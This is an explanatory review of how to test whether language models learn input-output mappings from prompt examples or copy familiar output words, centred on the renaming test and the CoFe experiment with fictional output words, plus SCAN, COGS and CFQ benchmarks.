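# Copying output words or learning the mapping: how to test what language models take from examples in a prompt

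## Learning from examples in a prompt, and two explanations of it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task specified by examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-line prompt: "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci" and "goodbye->". A capable model continues with "au revoir". The first two lines are demonstrations, which each pair an input with its output. The last line contains the query, the new input the model must answer. The mapping is the rule that links inputs to outputs, here translation into French.

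A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It builds a longer answer by adding one token at a time and predicting again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers behind these predictions, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 and made learning from examples in a prompt famous, typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. Its "learning" curves come from adding examples alone, without updating the weights. Whatever the model learns from the examples therefore exists only in its temporary internal values while it processes that prompt.

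Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers and revise the list layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head divides a fixed amount of weight among that position and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in proportion to their weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies information about that token forward. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

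### Surface patterns, the mapping, or a task already known

According to one explanation of in-context learning, the model reproduces output words and patterns because they are frequent or recent in the prompt, or because they appear near text that resembles the query. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this explanation in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. They repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only two tokens of a repeated sentence and replaced the rest with new random tokens in each repetition. The first of the two tokens still made the second more likely. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions; when other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, whatever the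 distance. Yan and colleagues trace this tendency to ordinary text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again.

On this view, an answer results from many such links, which sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. The links help when they limit the model to the right kind of answer, such as one of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test, but they can also lead it to a wrong one. Yan and colleagues show LLaMA-65B answering "True" when asked whether a sentence about falling revenue was positive, which they attribute to the repetition of "True" after "Answer:" in the demonstrations. Most of their measurements of the links come from random sentences, which had no mapping to learn. These measurements show that the tendency exists, but not how much of ordinary in-context learning it explains.

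Similar wording can mislead a model in the same way. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) pairs the query "I despise this show for its lack of originality" with a demonstration labelled positive, "I adore this show despite its lack of originality". A model that copied the label of the most similarly worded demonstration would wrongly label the query positive.

The rival explanation is that the model works out the mapping and applies it. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as inferring the relation the pairs share and then applying it to a new input. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same answer on most prompts.

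Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built prompts on which the two explanations predict different answers. One prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations: "small one gib" becomes "gib-il-um", "small many vok" becomes "vok-il-nak" and "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The query is "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest demonstration, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues measured the copied answer's share of the total probability that a model gave to these two answers. Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer a share of at least 70 per cent, eight gave it at most 30 per cent, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while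 the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Neither explanation is true of language models in general, so each model has to be tested separately.

A third possibility is that the model uses the examples only to identify a task it already knows. If it knows French, the only thing it needs to learn from "hello->bonjour" is that translation is wanted. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition. The model identifies a familiar task from the look of the inputs and outputs, without using how they are paired, and then relies on what it knew before. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs. Task recognition would explain why giving the demonstrations random labels barely hurt performance in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). One model can do both, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning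 in In-Context Learning* (2025) found separate attention heads for the two. Removing one set made recognition collapse, while removing the other mainly reduced accuracy.

A model can copy words from the prompt as part of applying the mapping, so signs of copying are not necessarily evidence against the mapping. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use prompts in which sentences about pleasant experiences carry the label "foo" and complaints carry "bar". The words did not have these meanings in training, so even a model that understands the task perfectly must get the word "bar" from the prompt. In the three models that Gao and Gao analyzed, some heads store beside each label the class of the sentence before it. Other heads then find the labels whose stored class matches the query and copy them. Here copying is the last step in applying the mapping. *In-Context Algebra*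 (2025) reports that transformers also develop copying mechanisms, among others, when trained on sequences in which every token gets a new meaning in each sequence.

The two explanations therefore differ in what determines which word the model copies. *Contrast Matters* (2026) calls copying "blind" when a model reuses an output from the prompt regardless of how closely the query resembles the input paired with that output. In its experiments, blind copying faded over training when the examples in the prompt were random, and stayed higher when they always resembled the query.

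### The renaming test

If the model has worked out the mapping, the particular words in which the outputs are written should not matter. Let D be the demonstrations, x the query and M(D, x) the model's answer. Let r be a one-to-one renaming of output words, and let rD be the same demonstrations after r has replaced every output word, with all inputs left alone. A learner of the mapping satisfies

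M(rD, x) = r(M(D, x)).

Renaming the outputs and then asking the question gives the same result as asking first and renaming the answer. The renaming must be one-to-one, because two outputs with the same new name would be indistinguishable.

Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and researchers have also studied it outside language. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) proves the same formula, as an equality of probability distributions, for a learner that assigns randomly drawn codes to its labels. Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025), in *EquiTabPFN*, require it of models that classify the rows of a table. It should not matter whether "red" is class one and "blue" class two or the reverse. They show that TabPFN, a well-known model of this kind, does not meet this requirement. Given nine points, each in its own class, it drew different boundaries when only the numbering of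 the classes changed.

Arbel and colleagues also prove that breaking the formula can only lower a model's accuracy, provided (among other conditions) that the data have no preferred naming. Natural language does not meet that condition. The word "positive" goes with praise, so letting the names influence its answers can help a model predict text. A failure of the formula is therefore evidence about what the model uses, but not necessarily a defect in a model built to predict ordinary text.

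A small command language shows how the test works. Each command has a verb and a count, and the output is a string of actions. The demonstrations are "walk once" → WALK, "walk twice" → WALK WALK and "jump once" → JUMP. The query is "jump twice", and the correct answer is JUMP JUMP. One renaming replaces WALK with ZUP and JUMP with KEL, both made-up words, so the correct answer becomes KEL KEL. Another swaps WALK and JUMP, so the correct answer becomes WALK WALK. The table shows the answers four idealised strategies would give.

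| Strategy | Original words | ZUP and KEL | WALK and JUMP exchanged | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the mapping | JUMP JUMP | KEL KEL | WALK WALK | holds |
| Copy the most recent output | JUMP | KEL | WALK | holds |
| Pick the output word spelled like the verb, then apply the count | JUMP JUMP | no match, so a guess | JUMP JUMP | fails |
| Recognise a known task: write the verb in capitals | JUMP JUMP | JUMP JUMP | JUMP JUMP | fails |

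The second row shows that a model that always copies the latest output passes the test every time, even though all its answers are wrong. The formula is therefore informative only where the model answers correctly with the original words. If it is still right after the renaming, its success did not depend on those words. If it is now wrong, its success depended partly on them, through their spelling or through what the model associated with them from training. The wrong answers help distinguish these two causes. For example, a model that replies JUMP JUMP when every demonstration uses ZUP and KEL is drawing on something outside the demonstrated outputs.

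Neither result is conclusive on its own. A model may have the mapping right and still fail on a made-up word, for example because the word splits into several unfamiliar tokens. A model could also pass by finding the query's input among the demonstrations and copying the output beside it. The command language prevents this because "jump twice" appears in no demonstration.

Output-word replacement also differs from an older use of equivariance in research on such commands. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, designed a network in which exchanging "walk" and "jump" in the command exchanges WALK and JUMP in the output. Inputs and outputs change together, so "walk" still means WALK. Output-word replacement changes only the outputs. The rule for "twice" stays the same, but the lexicon, the part of the mapping that pairs single input words with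 single output words, is new, and the model has to take it from the demonstrations.

### New combinations, and sentences turned into logical forms

Answering "jump twice" after seeing "jump once" and "walk twice" is a case of compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. It rests on the principle of compositionality, that the meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, recount an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans that explains why new combinations matter so much as evidence. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, a speaker could understand all hundred possible sentences either by knowing twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, or by memorising a hundred separate sentence meanings. Both kinds of speaker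 would behave identically on those sentences. But if a new name were introduced in a single sentence, only the speaker with the rule would immediately understand it with the other nine predicates.

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, turn this into two conditions for a prompt. The demonstrations must contain every word needed for the query but leave out the combination being tested. The task is semantic parsing, translating a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression of its meaning. "The goose baked" becomes BAKE ( GOOSE , NONE , NONE ), where the three positions in the brackets are for whoever acts, whatever the action affects, and a recipient. "A teacher noticed a chicken" becomes NOTICE ( TEACHER , CHICKEN , NONE ). From these two demonstrations, a model should be able to parse "A teacher baked the chicken" as BAKE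 ( TEACHER , CHICKEN , NONE ), which does not appear in the prompt.

Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, describe such tasks as a lexicon plus a procedure that combines its entries based only on their types and relations, not on which words they are. Semantic parsing therefore suits the renaming test, because BAKE can become any string while the brackets, the commas and the order of the places stay the same. An and colleagues similarly say that recombination should ideally not depend on the surface form of the words, although accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced words such as CAT with random strings such as MXR. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models...*, also hold that a model should cope with symbols whose names do not fit their meanings. In their tests, which used a small formal language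 for questions about tables, such names affected both how well models extracted the meaning of symbols from examples and how well they combined them.

A task of this kind tests more than a two-label task does. When the only possible answers are "foo" and "bar", a guess is right half the time, and the complete correct answer is almost always in the prompt, where it can be copied. A logical form with one verb and two nouns, each chosen from ten candidates, has 1,000 possible answers even for a model that already gets the brackets and commas right. The outputs can also be renamed in more ways, since two labels can only be swapped, while ten output words can be rearranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Errors are easier to interpret too, because a wrong noun in the right place suggests a problem with the lexicon, and a misplaced bracket suggests a problem with the rules of combination. The two-label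 task is still easier to analyze inside a model, because the whole answer depends on a preference between two words.

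## How the CoFe experiment changed only the output words

Replacing CAT with MXR was the last step of a larger study, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2023. An and colleagues mainly wanted to know which demonstrations help a model combine familiar words in new ways. They built a set of test cases called CoFe and found a method of choosing demonstrations that made some kinds of query almost trivial for the best models. When they kept this method and changed only the output words, the models got about half as many answers right.

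### The test cases

CoFe takes its sentences from *COGS* (2020), a benchmark by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen. COGS test sentences use words in grammatical roles that those words never fill in the training sentences. An and colleagues turned COGS into 4,785 test cases, each with one query and ten demonstrations. A program picks the demonstrations from a bank of 24,155 sentences paired with their logical forms.

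CoFe also rewrites the logical forms from COGS. COGS tracks who did what with numbered variables such as x_1, while CoFe puts the words themselves in the brackets. NONE fills an empty place, and CCOMP attaches a clause that begins with "that". The other output words are the English words in capitals, with verbs in their basic form, so "screamed" becomes SCREAM. This spelling is common in semantic parsing, and it lets a model get nearly every output word from the query without using the demonstrations.

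The program keeps the tested combination out of the prompt by rejecting any sentence that contains it. The other condition is that the demonstrations cover the query's words. They contain 99.7 per cent of those words on average, and 98.8 per cent in the worst category.

The tested combinations fall into five categories. In *primitive substitution*, a demonstration gives a noun only by itself, such as "shark" → SHARK, and the query uses it in a sentence, "The shark drew a boy". In *primitive structural alternation*, a familiar verb appears in a new sentence pattern, as "baked" did in the example of the teacher and the chicken. In *phrase recombination*, the demonstrations attach phrases such as "in a room" only to the object of a sentence, and the query attaches one to the subject. For example, the query "A visitor in the pile rolled a resident" becomes ROLL ( IN ( VISITOR , PILE ) , RESIDENT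 , NONE ). In *longer chain*, the query strings together up to 12 "that" clauses, and in *deeper nesting*, it puts up to 12 phrases with "in", "on" or "beside" inside one another. No sentence in the bank repeats either pattern more than twice.

### Which demonstrations helped

An and colleagues first chose ten demonstrations at random from those that covered the query's words. Davinci, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, scored only 69.4 per cent on primitive substitution. GPT2-Large, less than a two-hundredth of its size, scored 93.6 per cent after they fine-tuned it on the whole bank, adjusting its weights to fit those sentences.

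They then made the program prefer demonstrations built like the query. It compares parse trees, diagrams of how the parts of a sentence group together, and gives each candidate a score:

Match(T, T′) = w_p · |P(T) ∩ P(T′)| + w_s · |S(T) ∩ [S(T′) − S(C)]| − w_c · depth(T′)

T is the query's tree and T′ is the candidate's. P(T) is the set of words in a tree, and S(T) is the set of partial structures in it, such as a subject followed by a verb and an object. The vertical bars count the members of a set, so the first term counts shared words and the second counts shared structures. C is the set of demonstrations already in the prompt, and subtracting S(C) favours variety because a structure then counts only the first time. The last term penalises deep, complicated sentences. An and colleagues set w_p to 100 and w_s to 1 so that covering the words always took priority. The program adds the score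 for the English sentences to the score for their logical forms, picks the candidate with the highest total, and repeats until it has ten.

Choosing examples for structural similarity, without also considering variety and simplicity, raised the average accuracy of code-davinci-002, the best of six models, from 60.9 to 75.6 per cent.

| Category | Test cases | Words covered only | Similar structure as well |
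|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive substitution | 1,100 | 92.2 | 99.8 |
| Primitive structural alternation | 700 | 77.1 | 99.7 |
| Phrase recombination | 1,000 | 60.8 | 65.3 |
| Longer chain | 1,000 | 62.1 | 87.0 |
| Deeper nesting | 985 | 12.3 | 26.0 |
| Average of the five | | 60.9 | 75.6 |

The other five models gained too, and davinci now beat the fine-tuned GPT2-Large on primitive substitution, with 97.5 per cent. The program uses the query's correct logical form to pick demonstrations, which nobody could do in practice. When An and colleagues matched only the English sentences, code-davinci-002 still averaged 75.4 per cent.

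Phrase recombination gained least from similarity and most from variety, which raised its score from 65.3 to 80.0 per cent. One of the paper's examples suggests why. For the query "A girl in the house slept", nine of the ten demonstrations chosen for similarity alone contain SLEEP followed by a bare noun, as in SLEEP ( LUKE , NONE , NONE ). The model also put a bare noun straight after SLEEP, answering SLEEP ( GIRL , IN ( NONE , HOUSE ) , NONE ). It answered correctly when a more varied prompt included only one such demonstration. The mistake looks much like the repetition effect that Yan and colleagues measured, but with ordinary words. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, also found large gains on three other sets of semantic parsing tasks when the demonstrations together covered all the structures an answer needs.

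Simple demonstrations also helped. On phrase recombination, code-davinci-002 scored 67.6 per cent when the program prioritised shallow sentences and 56.9 per cent when it prioritised deep ones. The order of the demonstrations had little effect, and no model's average changed by more than 1.5 points among the three orders An and colleagues tried.

The models also needed demonstrations of English constructions they must have known already. For "Matthew shipped the professor a chair", one prompt included only demonstrations that put the recipient elsewhere in the sentence, such as "A cat offered the rose to a professor". The model kept the nouns in their original order and answered SHIP ( MATTHEW , PROFESSOR , CHAIR ), which means that Matthew shipped the professor to the chair. It got the sentence right when the prompt included demonstrations such as "Matthew lended Emma a cake".

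### Replacing the output words

An and colleagues replaced output words with random letter strings of the same length, so HOUSE became NVCWI, SCREAM became KXSKRS and IN became ES. They left the brackets, the commas, NONE, CCOMP and all the English sentences unchanged. In the renaming test's terms, r maps each capitalised English word to its random string.

The experiment used three models and placed the demonstrations that share the most words with the query closest to it, because that order worked better here than the usual one. The paper reports one number per model (34.7, 34.1 and 27.6 per cent) and calls the results "huge drops". These numbers are best read as percentage points lost, because the paper writes other differences the same way, such as "24.2%" for the gap between 93.6 and 69.4. The last column shows the accuracy with ordinary words and the same demonstration order, minus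 these drops.

| Model | Ordinary words | Points lost | Fictional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 74.2 | 34.7 | 39.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 66.0 | 34.1 | 31.9 |
| code-cushman-002 | 60.0 | 27.6 | 32.4 |

If the printed numbers were instead the accuracies after the replacement, the losses would be 39.5, 31.9 and 32.4 points. On either reading, each model lost roughly half of its correct answers.

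Some loss of accuracy with fictional words is unsurprising. With ordinary words, a model that has learned to write the query's words in capitals needs the demonstrations only for the arrangement. With fictional words, it has to find every output word in the demonstrations, and exact-match accuracy counts an answer as wrong if a single word is wrong. If a model looks up each word correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a whole six-word answer right only 53 per cent of the time. A model could therefore lose nearly half its score even if it had learned the rules of combination perfectly.

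To check for that, An and colleagues also measured structural accuracy, which scores only the brackets and commas of an answer, so a wrong word in the right place doesn't lower it. Structural accuracy fell too, though they give no figure for the drop. They compare it with exact-match accuracy on ordinary words rather than with structural accuracy on ordinary words. Every exactly correct answer also has correct brackets and commas, so structural accuracy on ordinary words must have been at least as high as exact-match accuracy. The true loss of structure is therefore at least as large as the one they show.

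### One wrong answer, step by step

An and colleagues print one test case in both versions, with the answers of code-davinci-002. The query, from phrase recombination, is "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". These are the ten demonstrations with fictional words, in the order of the prompt and cut to the parts that bear on the query:

| | English | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | William shortened the cookie on a tray | UPVIENL ( ZKCJBMB , ZY ( TXHMRM , UECQ ) , NONE ) |
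| 2 | … the baby on a stage | … ZY ( VYVA , PEDQY ) … |
| 3 | Elizabeth screamed | KXSKRS ( OWKPPDAJM , NONE , NONE ) |
| 4 | A hero screamed | KXSKRS ( ZUNS , NONE , NONE ) |
| 5 | The crocodile screamed | KXSKRS ( QPAKTMJAF , NONE , NONE ) |
| 6 | … a ball on the table in a house to a baby | … ZY ( HFJZ , ES ( RGIJS , NVCWI ) ) , VYVA ) |
| 7 | … a cake in a can in the house | … ES ( QXGW , ES ( VSP , NVCWI ) ) … |
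| 8 | … the mandarin in the room in the house | … ES ( PLNLARRT , ES ( ETIO , NVCWI ) ) … |
| 9 | The baby floated a cake beside the cabinet in the house | PSEGL ( VYVA , CIDPYO ( QXGW , ES ( DBZKXEC , NVCWI ) ) , NONE ) |
| 10 | … the donut on the tripod in the house | … ZY ( QXKYR , ES ( OEHBXJ , NVCWI ) ) … |

The first step is to work out the lexicon. The outputs for the three sentences about screaming all begin with KXSKRS, so KXSKRS means "scream". Likewise, VYVA appears in the outputs for the three sentences that mention a baby, and ZY appears in the outputs for the four that contain "on".

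"In" and "house" are harder to tell apart. Both words occur in each of the last five sentences and in none of the first five, and the same is true of ES and NVCWI in the outputs. Counting settles it. The sentences about the can and the room contain "in" twice but "house" once, and their outputs contain ES twice but NVCWI once. So ES is "in" and NVCWI is "house". (The random strings are as long as the words they replace, which gives the same answer.)

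"Tray", "William", "shortened" and "cookie" all occur only in the first sentence, so the model needs the brackets to tell which output word means "tray". ZY ( VYVA , PEDQY ) stands for "the baby on a stage" and VYVA is the baby, so the second item in the brackets after ZY must be what the first is on. UECQ is therefore the tray in ZY ( TXHMRM , UECQ ). Even learning this one word requires some grasp of the structure.

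The demonstrations also show how to nest the phrases. "A ball on the table in a house" and "the donut on the tripod in the house" both put an ES bracket inside a ZY bracket. Filling in the baby and the tray gives ZY ( VYVA , ES ( UECQ , NVCWI ) ). In all the demonstrations such a phrase stands in the second place of the verb's bracket, the one for the thing affected. But the baby is the one screaming, so this phrase belongs in the first place. That is the combination the prompt leaves out. The correct answer is

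KXSKRS ( ZY ( VYVA , ES ( UECQ , NVCWI ) ) , NONE , NONE )

and code-davinci-002 gave

KXSKRS ( ZY ( VYVA , UECQ ) , NONE , NONE )

With ordinary words, the model had given the correct answer, SCREAM ( ON ( BABY , IN ( TRAY , HOUSE ) ) , NONE , NONE ).

The wrong answer correctly translates a shorter sentence, "The baby on a tray screamed". The model produced the right string for the tray, although the prompt shows it only once, at the end furthest from the query. It also passed the test the case was designed for, by putting the phrase in the first position, where no demonstration had put one. But it left out "in the house", which half of the demonstrations contain, and one level of brackets with it.

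Copying could produce this error. "ZY ( VYVA ," occurs word for word in the second demonstration, followed by a single noun and a closing bracket, and ", UECQ ) , NONE" occurs in the first. Joined, they give the middle of the model's answer. But the version with ordinary words contains the same two pieces, "ON ( BABY ," and ", TRAY ) , NONE", and the model did not join them there. If copying caused the error, something in the ordinary words must have prevented it. It may have been the query, which contains the missing IN and HOUSE in that version, but a single case cannot confirm this.

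### How much weight the result can bear

An and colleagues conclude that the model's prediction of the "structural sketch", the arrangement of brackets, is "not decoupled" from word-level patterns. By the standard of the renaming test, all three models fail, and some of their errors are in the brackets, which renaming does not change.

The experiment's main strength is in identifying the cause of the drop, since only the output words changed while the English sentences and the rules of combination stayed the same. The drop is also unlikely to be due to chance in which sentences were in the test. With 4,785 cases, that kind of chance variation changes an average by about one point, and the loss is about thirty times as large.

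The reason the words mattered is less certain. The fictional words are unfamiliar, break into more tokens and no longer resemble their English counterparts, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also replaces verbs and prepositions along with nouns, and in CoFe the verbs and prepositions open brackets. IN is always followed by a bracket with two places, and a verb by one with three. When ES replaces IN, a model must learn both that ES means "in" and that a two-place bracket follows it. Some of the lost structure may therefore come from failing to learn the new words. Replacing only the nouns would separate problems with structure from problems with vocabulary, because every word that opens a bracket would stay familiar, but An and colleagues report no such run.

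With ordinary words, code-davinci-002 often built nearly the right brackets for deeper nesting but put the wrong words in them, which suggests that the model can get the structure right without getting the words right. For a cake "on the table on a stool in the container", it nested everything correctly but swapped one IN with one ON. Its answers in this category contained 96.8 per cent of the expected words, but only 26.0 per cent of the answers were entirely correct. So the claim that structure depends on words holds for the fictional strings, but is weaker as a general description of how the model works.

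The published averages also don't show which categories lost points. Phrase recombination, longer chain and deeper nesting together contribute 35.7 of the 75.6 points that code-davinci-002 scored with similar demonstrations, so the whole drop could in principle have come from these three categories, with no loss in the two simple ones. Longer chain is an obvious candidate because its answers average about 77 tokens, which leaves many chances for a wrong word.

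An and colleagues ran each condition once because of computing costs. They did not repeat it with other sets of demonstrations, and they report no second draw of random strings. The three models all belong to OpenAI's GPT series, so their results are hardly three independent confirmations. OpenAI has since retired the models, so nobody can repeat the original run. The results support the claim that for these models, which in 2022 and 2023 seemed to have nearly mastered simple recombination, a good deal of the overall score depended on output words they already knew.

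### Newer models

A search found no reruns of the fictional-word test on models from 2025 or 2026. The study with the most similar material is *The Curse of CoT* (2025), in which Zheng, Chen and colleagues gave 16 models COGS queries with ten demonstrations each. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 36.0 per cent correctly, DeepSeek-V3 30.8 and GPT-4o 25.3. Code-davinci-002 scored far higher on CoFe, but this does not show that the newer models were worse, because Zheng and colleagues sampled the demonstrations from the COGS test set and state no rule that they must cover the query's words. They also kept the ordinary output words, so their results cannot show what replacing those words would do. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered, which An and colleagues did not do, lowered the average on COGS from 19.7 to 14.9 per cent. Written reasoning therefore cannot be relied on to raise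 scores in a future rerun, at least with models of that generation.

*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) comes closer to testing the replacement itself. In this study, models write programs for a robot on a grid in a small language. One version of the language uses ordinary words such as "loop" as keywords, and the other uses strings such as "v_xkqm". Li and colleagues report a "sharp decline" with the strange keywords, but they compared the two versions on only one model, Xiaomi's Mimo-V2-flash. Its share of programs with exactly the right structure fell from 10.5 to 9.0 per cent, a difference of three programs out of 200. The programs had up to ten levels of nesting, so the model did badly even with ordinary keywords and its score had little room to fall. The study tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only with the strange keywords. The prompt also states the full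 grammar, so the task does not require a model to infer the rule from examples.

Other tests put the made-up words in the input. The problems in *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) give the positions of things relative to one another, and the model has to work out the direction from one to another. In one version, nonsense words replace the direction words, and the model has to learn their meanings from the demonstrations. The models tested struggled with new words of this kind, though they were more robust to other variation in the language of the problems. This result suggests that learning a lexicon from examples was hard for these models. It does not suggest that their answers depend on familiar output words, because the model has to understand the new words rather than produce them.

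The difficulty also depends on what the new word means. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B reached 87.1 per cent accuracy with made-up comparative words, which stand in for words like "taller". With made-up direction words, accuracy on equivalent restatements of the problems was only 54.6 per cent, and no tested model handled these words consistently, even when the prompt stated how each word related to its opposite. Both sets were equally new to the models, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the failure with direction words.

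## Choosing a benchmark with known rules

A renaming test needs a task with explicit rules, so that the tester can recompute the correct answer after any renaming, and a record of which combinations the examples leave out. Besides CoFe, the widely used benchmarks SCAN, COGS and CFQ offer both. These three differ in how much of the answer a model can guess from the wording of the input.

### Commands, sentences and database questions

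Each SCAN example pairs a command with a series of actions. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, generated all 20,910 commands that their small grammar allows. The commands use 13 words, and the outputs use six actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The command language in the renaming test example is a small version of SCAN.

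Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways. After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right, and one trained on only 4 per cent got about 93 per cent right. The networks did much worse when the commands were divided by length. After training on commands that need up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8 per cent right on the 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48. In the division closest to the renaming test, "jump" occurs in training only by itself, while the other verbs occur in every construction. Lake and Baroni write that the networks "fail spectacularly" when they then have to carry out commands such as "jump twice".

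COGS pairs English sentences with logical forms. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1), meaning that a cat, x_1, smiles in an event, x_2. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. COGS tests 21 kinds of held-out combination, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen put a familiar word in a new role; for instance, "hedgehog" is a subject in training and an object in testing. The other three need new structures: two kinds of deeper nesting, and a phrase such as "on the table" attached to the subject when such phrases were attached only to objects in training. Small networks trained only on COGS scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar combinations and 16 to 35 per cent on new ones.

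*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a 2025 survey of such tests, classes all the COGS cases as tests of strong systematicity, which involves using words or structures in positions where the learner has never met them. It suggests that one way of dividing SCAN into training and test examples may require only weak systematicity, in which words and structures stay in familiar positions. The difficulty of a test therefore depends as much on how the data is divided as on which benchmark is used.

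CFQ, short for Compositional Freebase Questions, comes from a 2020 paper by Daniel Keysers and colleagues. The task is to turn questions into queries in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. The query for "Who directed Elysium?" selects every x0 that is a person and directed the film. The part about directing is "?x0 ns:film.director.film m.0gwm_wy", where m.0gwm_wy is the film's identifier in the database. In CFQ's hardest splits, called maximum compound divergence (MCD), single elements are about equally common in training and testing, but their combinations differ as much as possible. According to *CompoST* (2025), transformers did well on CFQ when training and test combinations were similar, and much worse when they were not.

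| Benchmark | What testers hold out | How the output words relate to the input words |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | long action sequences, or "jump" in any longer command | four of the six actions are the input verbs in capitals; LTURN and RTURN abbreviate "turn left" and "turn right" |
| COGS | words in new roles, phrases in new places, deeper nesting | nouns and names are identical; verbs take their basic form; labels such as "agent" are additions |
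| CFQ | new combinations of familiar elements | relation names partly match ("directed" and "director"); identifiers do not match at all |

### Early scores with a few demonstrations

These benchmarks were meant for networks trained on thousands of examples. In 2022 several groups instead put a few of the examples in prompts to large language models.

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when the query needs new combinations. They took demonstrations and queries either from the same part of a benchmark (both from the training part, or both from the test part) or from different parts. If A_same and A_other are the average accuracies in these two conditions, then

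relative gap = (A_same − A_other) / A_same.

A model that scores 50 per cent with demonstrations from the same part and 40 per cent with demonstrations from the other part has a gap of 0.2, because its accuracy falls by a fifth. Of the four model families tested, only Codex, OpenAI's models for writing code, got more than 1 per cent right on SCAN or CFQ in either condition. The two Codex models had similar gaps on SCAN, but the larger one got 16 per cent of the new combinations right and the smaller one 2 per cent. The gap is therefore uninformative without the accuracy. Going from one demonstration to ten narrowed the gap on CFQ and widened it on SCAN.

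Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better, but its results varied greatly between benchmarks. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) gave it demonstrations that resembled the query. With one method of finding these demonstrations, accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent on familiar combinations to 65.0 per cent on new ones in COGS, and from 57.5 to 7.8 per cent in CFQ. Using the correct answer to help choose demonstrations raised accuracy on new combinations in CFQ to at most 21.7 per cent.

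The same year, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) presented a prompting method that nearly solved SCAN's length division. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks a long command into shorter ones and solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. For "look opposite right thrice", it solves "look opposite right" first and then the full phrase. Code-davinci-002, the best model in the CoFe experiment, scored 99.7 per cent with this method, 16.7 per cent with plain demonstrations, and 16.2 per cent with demonstrations that included written reasoning but did not break the command down.

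This near-perfect score shows that the model could apply SCAN's rules reliably once the prompt had spelled them out and cut the work into small steps, but not that it inferred them from input-output pairs. Zhou and colleagues chose 14 demonstrations that cover all the rules, and each one explains its answer, for instance that the output of "jump left" joins the outputs of "turn left" and "jump". The same pairs without the explanations gave the 16.7 per cent.

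### High scores when JUMP is "jump" in capitals

As in CoFe, a model can get most of SCAN's output words by writing the query's words in capitals, and two abbreviations cover the turns. A high score therefore shows that the model handles "twice", "around" and "after", but is almost no evidence of whether it took the lexicon from the prompt. The errors in least-to-most prompting are consistent with this. None of the 13 commands that code-davinci-002 got wrong in the length division came from confusing one verb with another. Six involved "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven the model treated "after" as "and".

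The same score meant more in 2018, because Lake and Baroni's networks started from random weights and treated each word as a single indivisible symbol, so JUMP was no more like "jump" than WALK was. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, keep this convention in their SCAN experiments and point out that the input words therefore give no clue to the output. Their networks have to learn from examples that "jump" goes with JUMP. A pretrained language model has already learned from a huge body of text that the two are the same word.

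Hosseini and colleagues tried to make the models rely on the prompt by choosing demonstrations that cover the words of the query and the expected answer. Ten demonstrations covered all of these words. A model could then take the vocabulary from the prompt, but it would not have to if it could already write "jump" in capitals.

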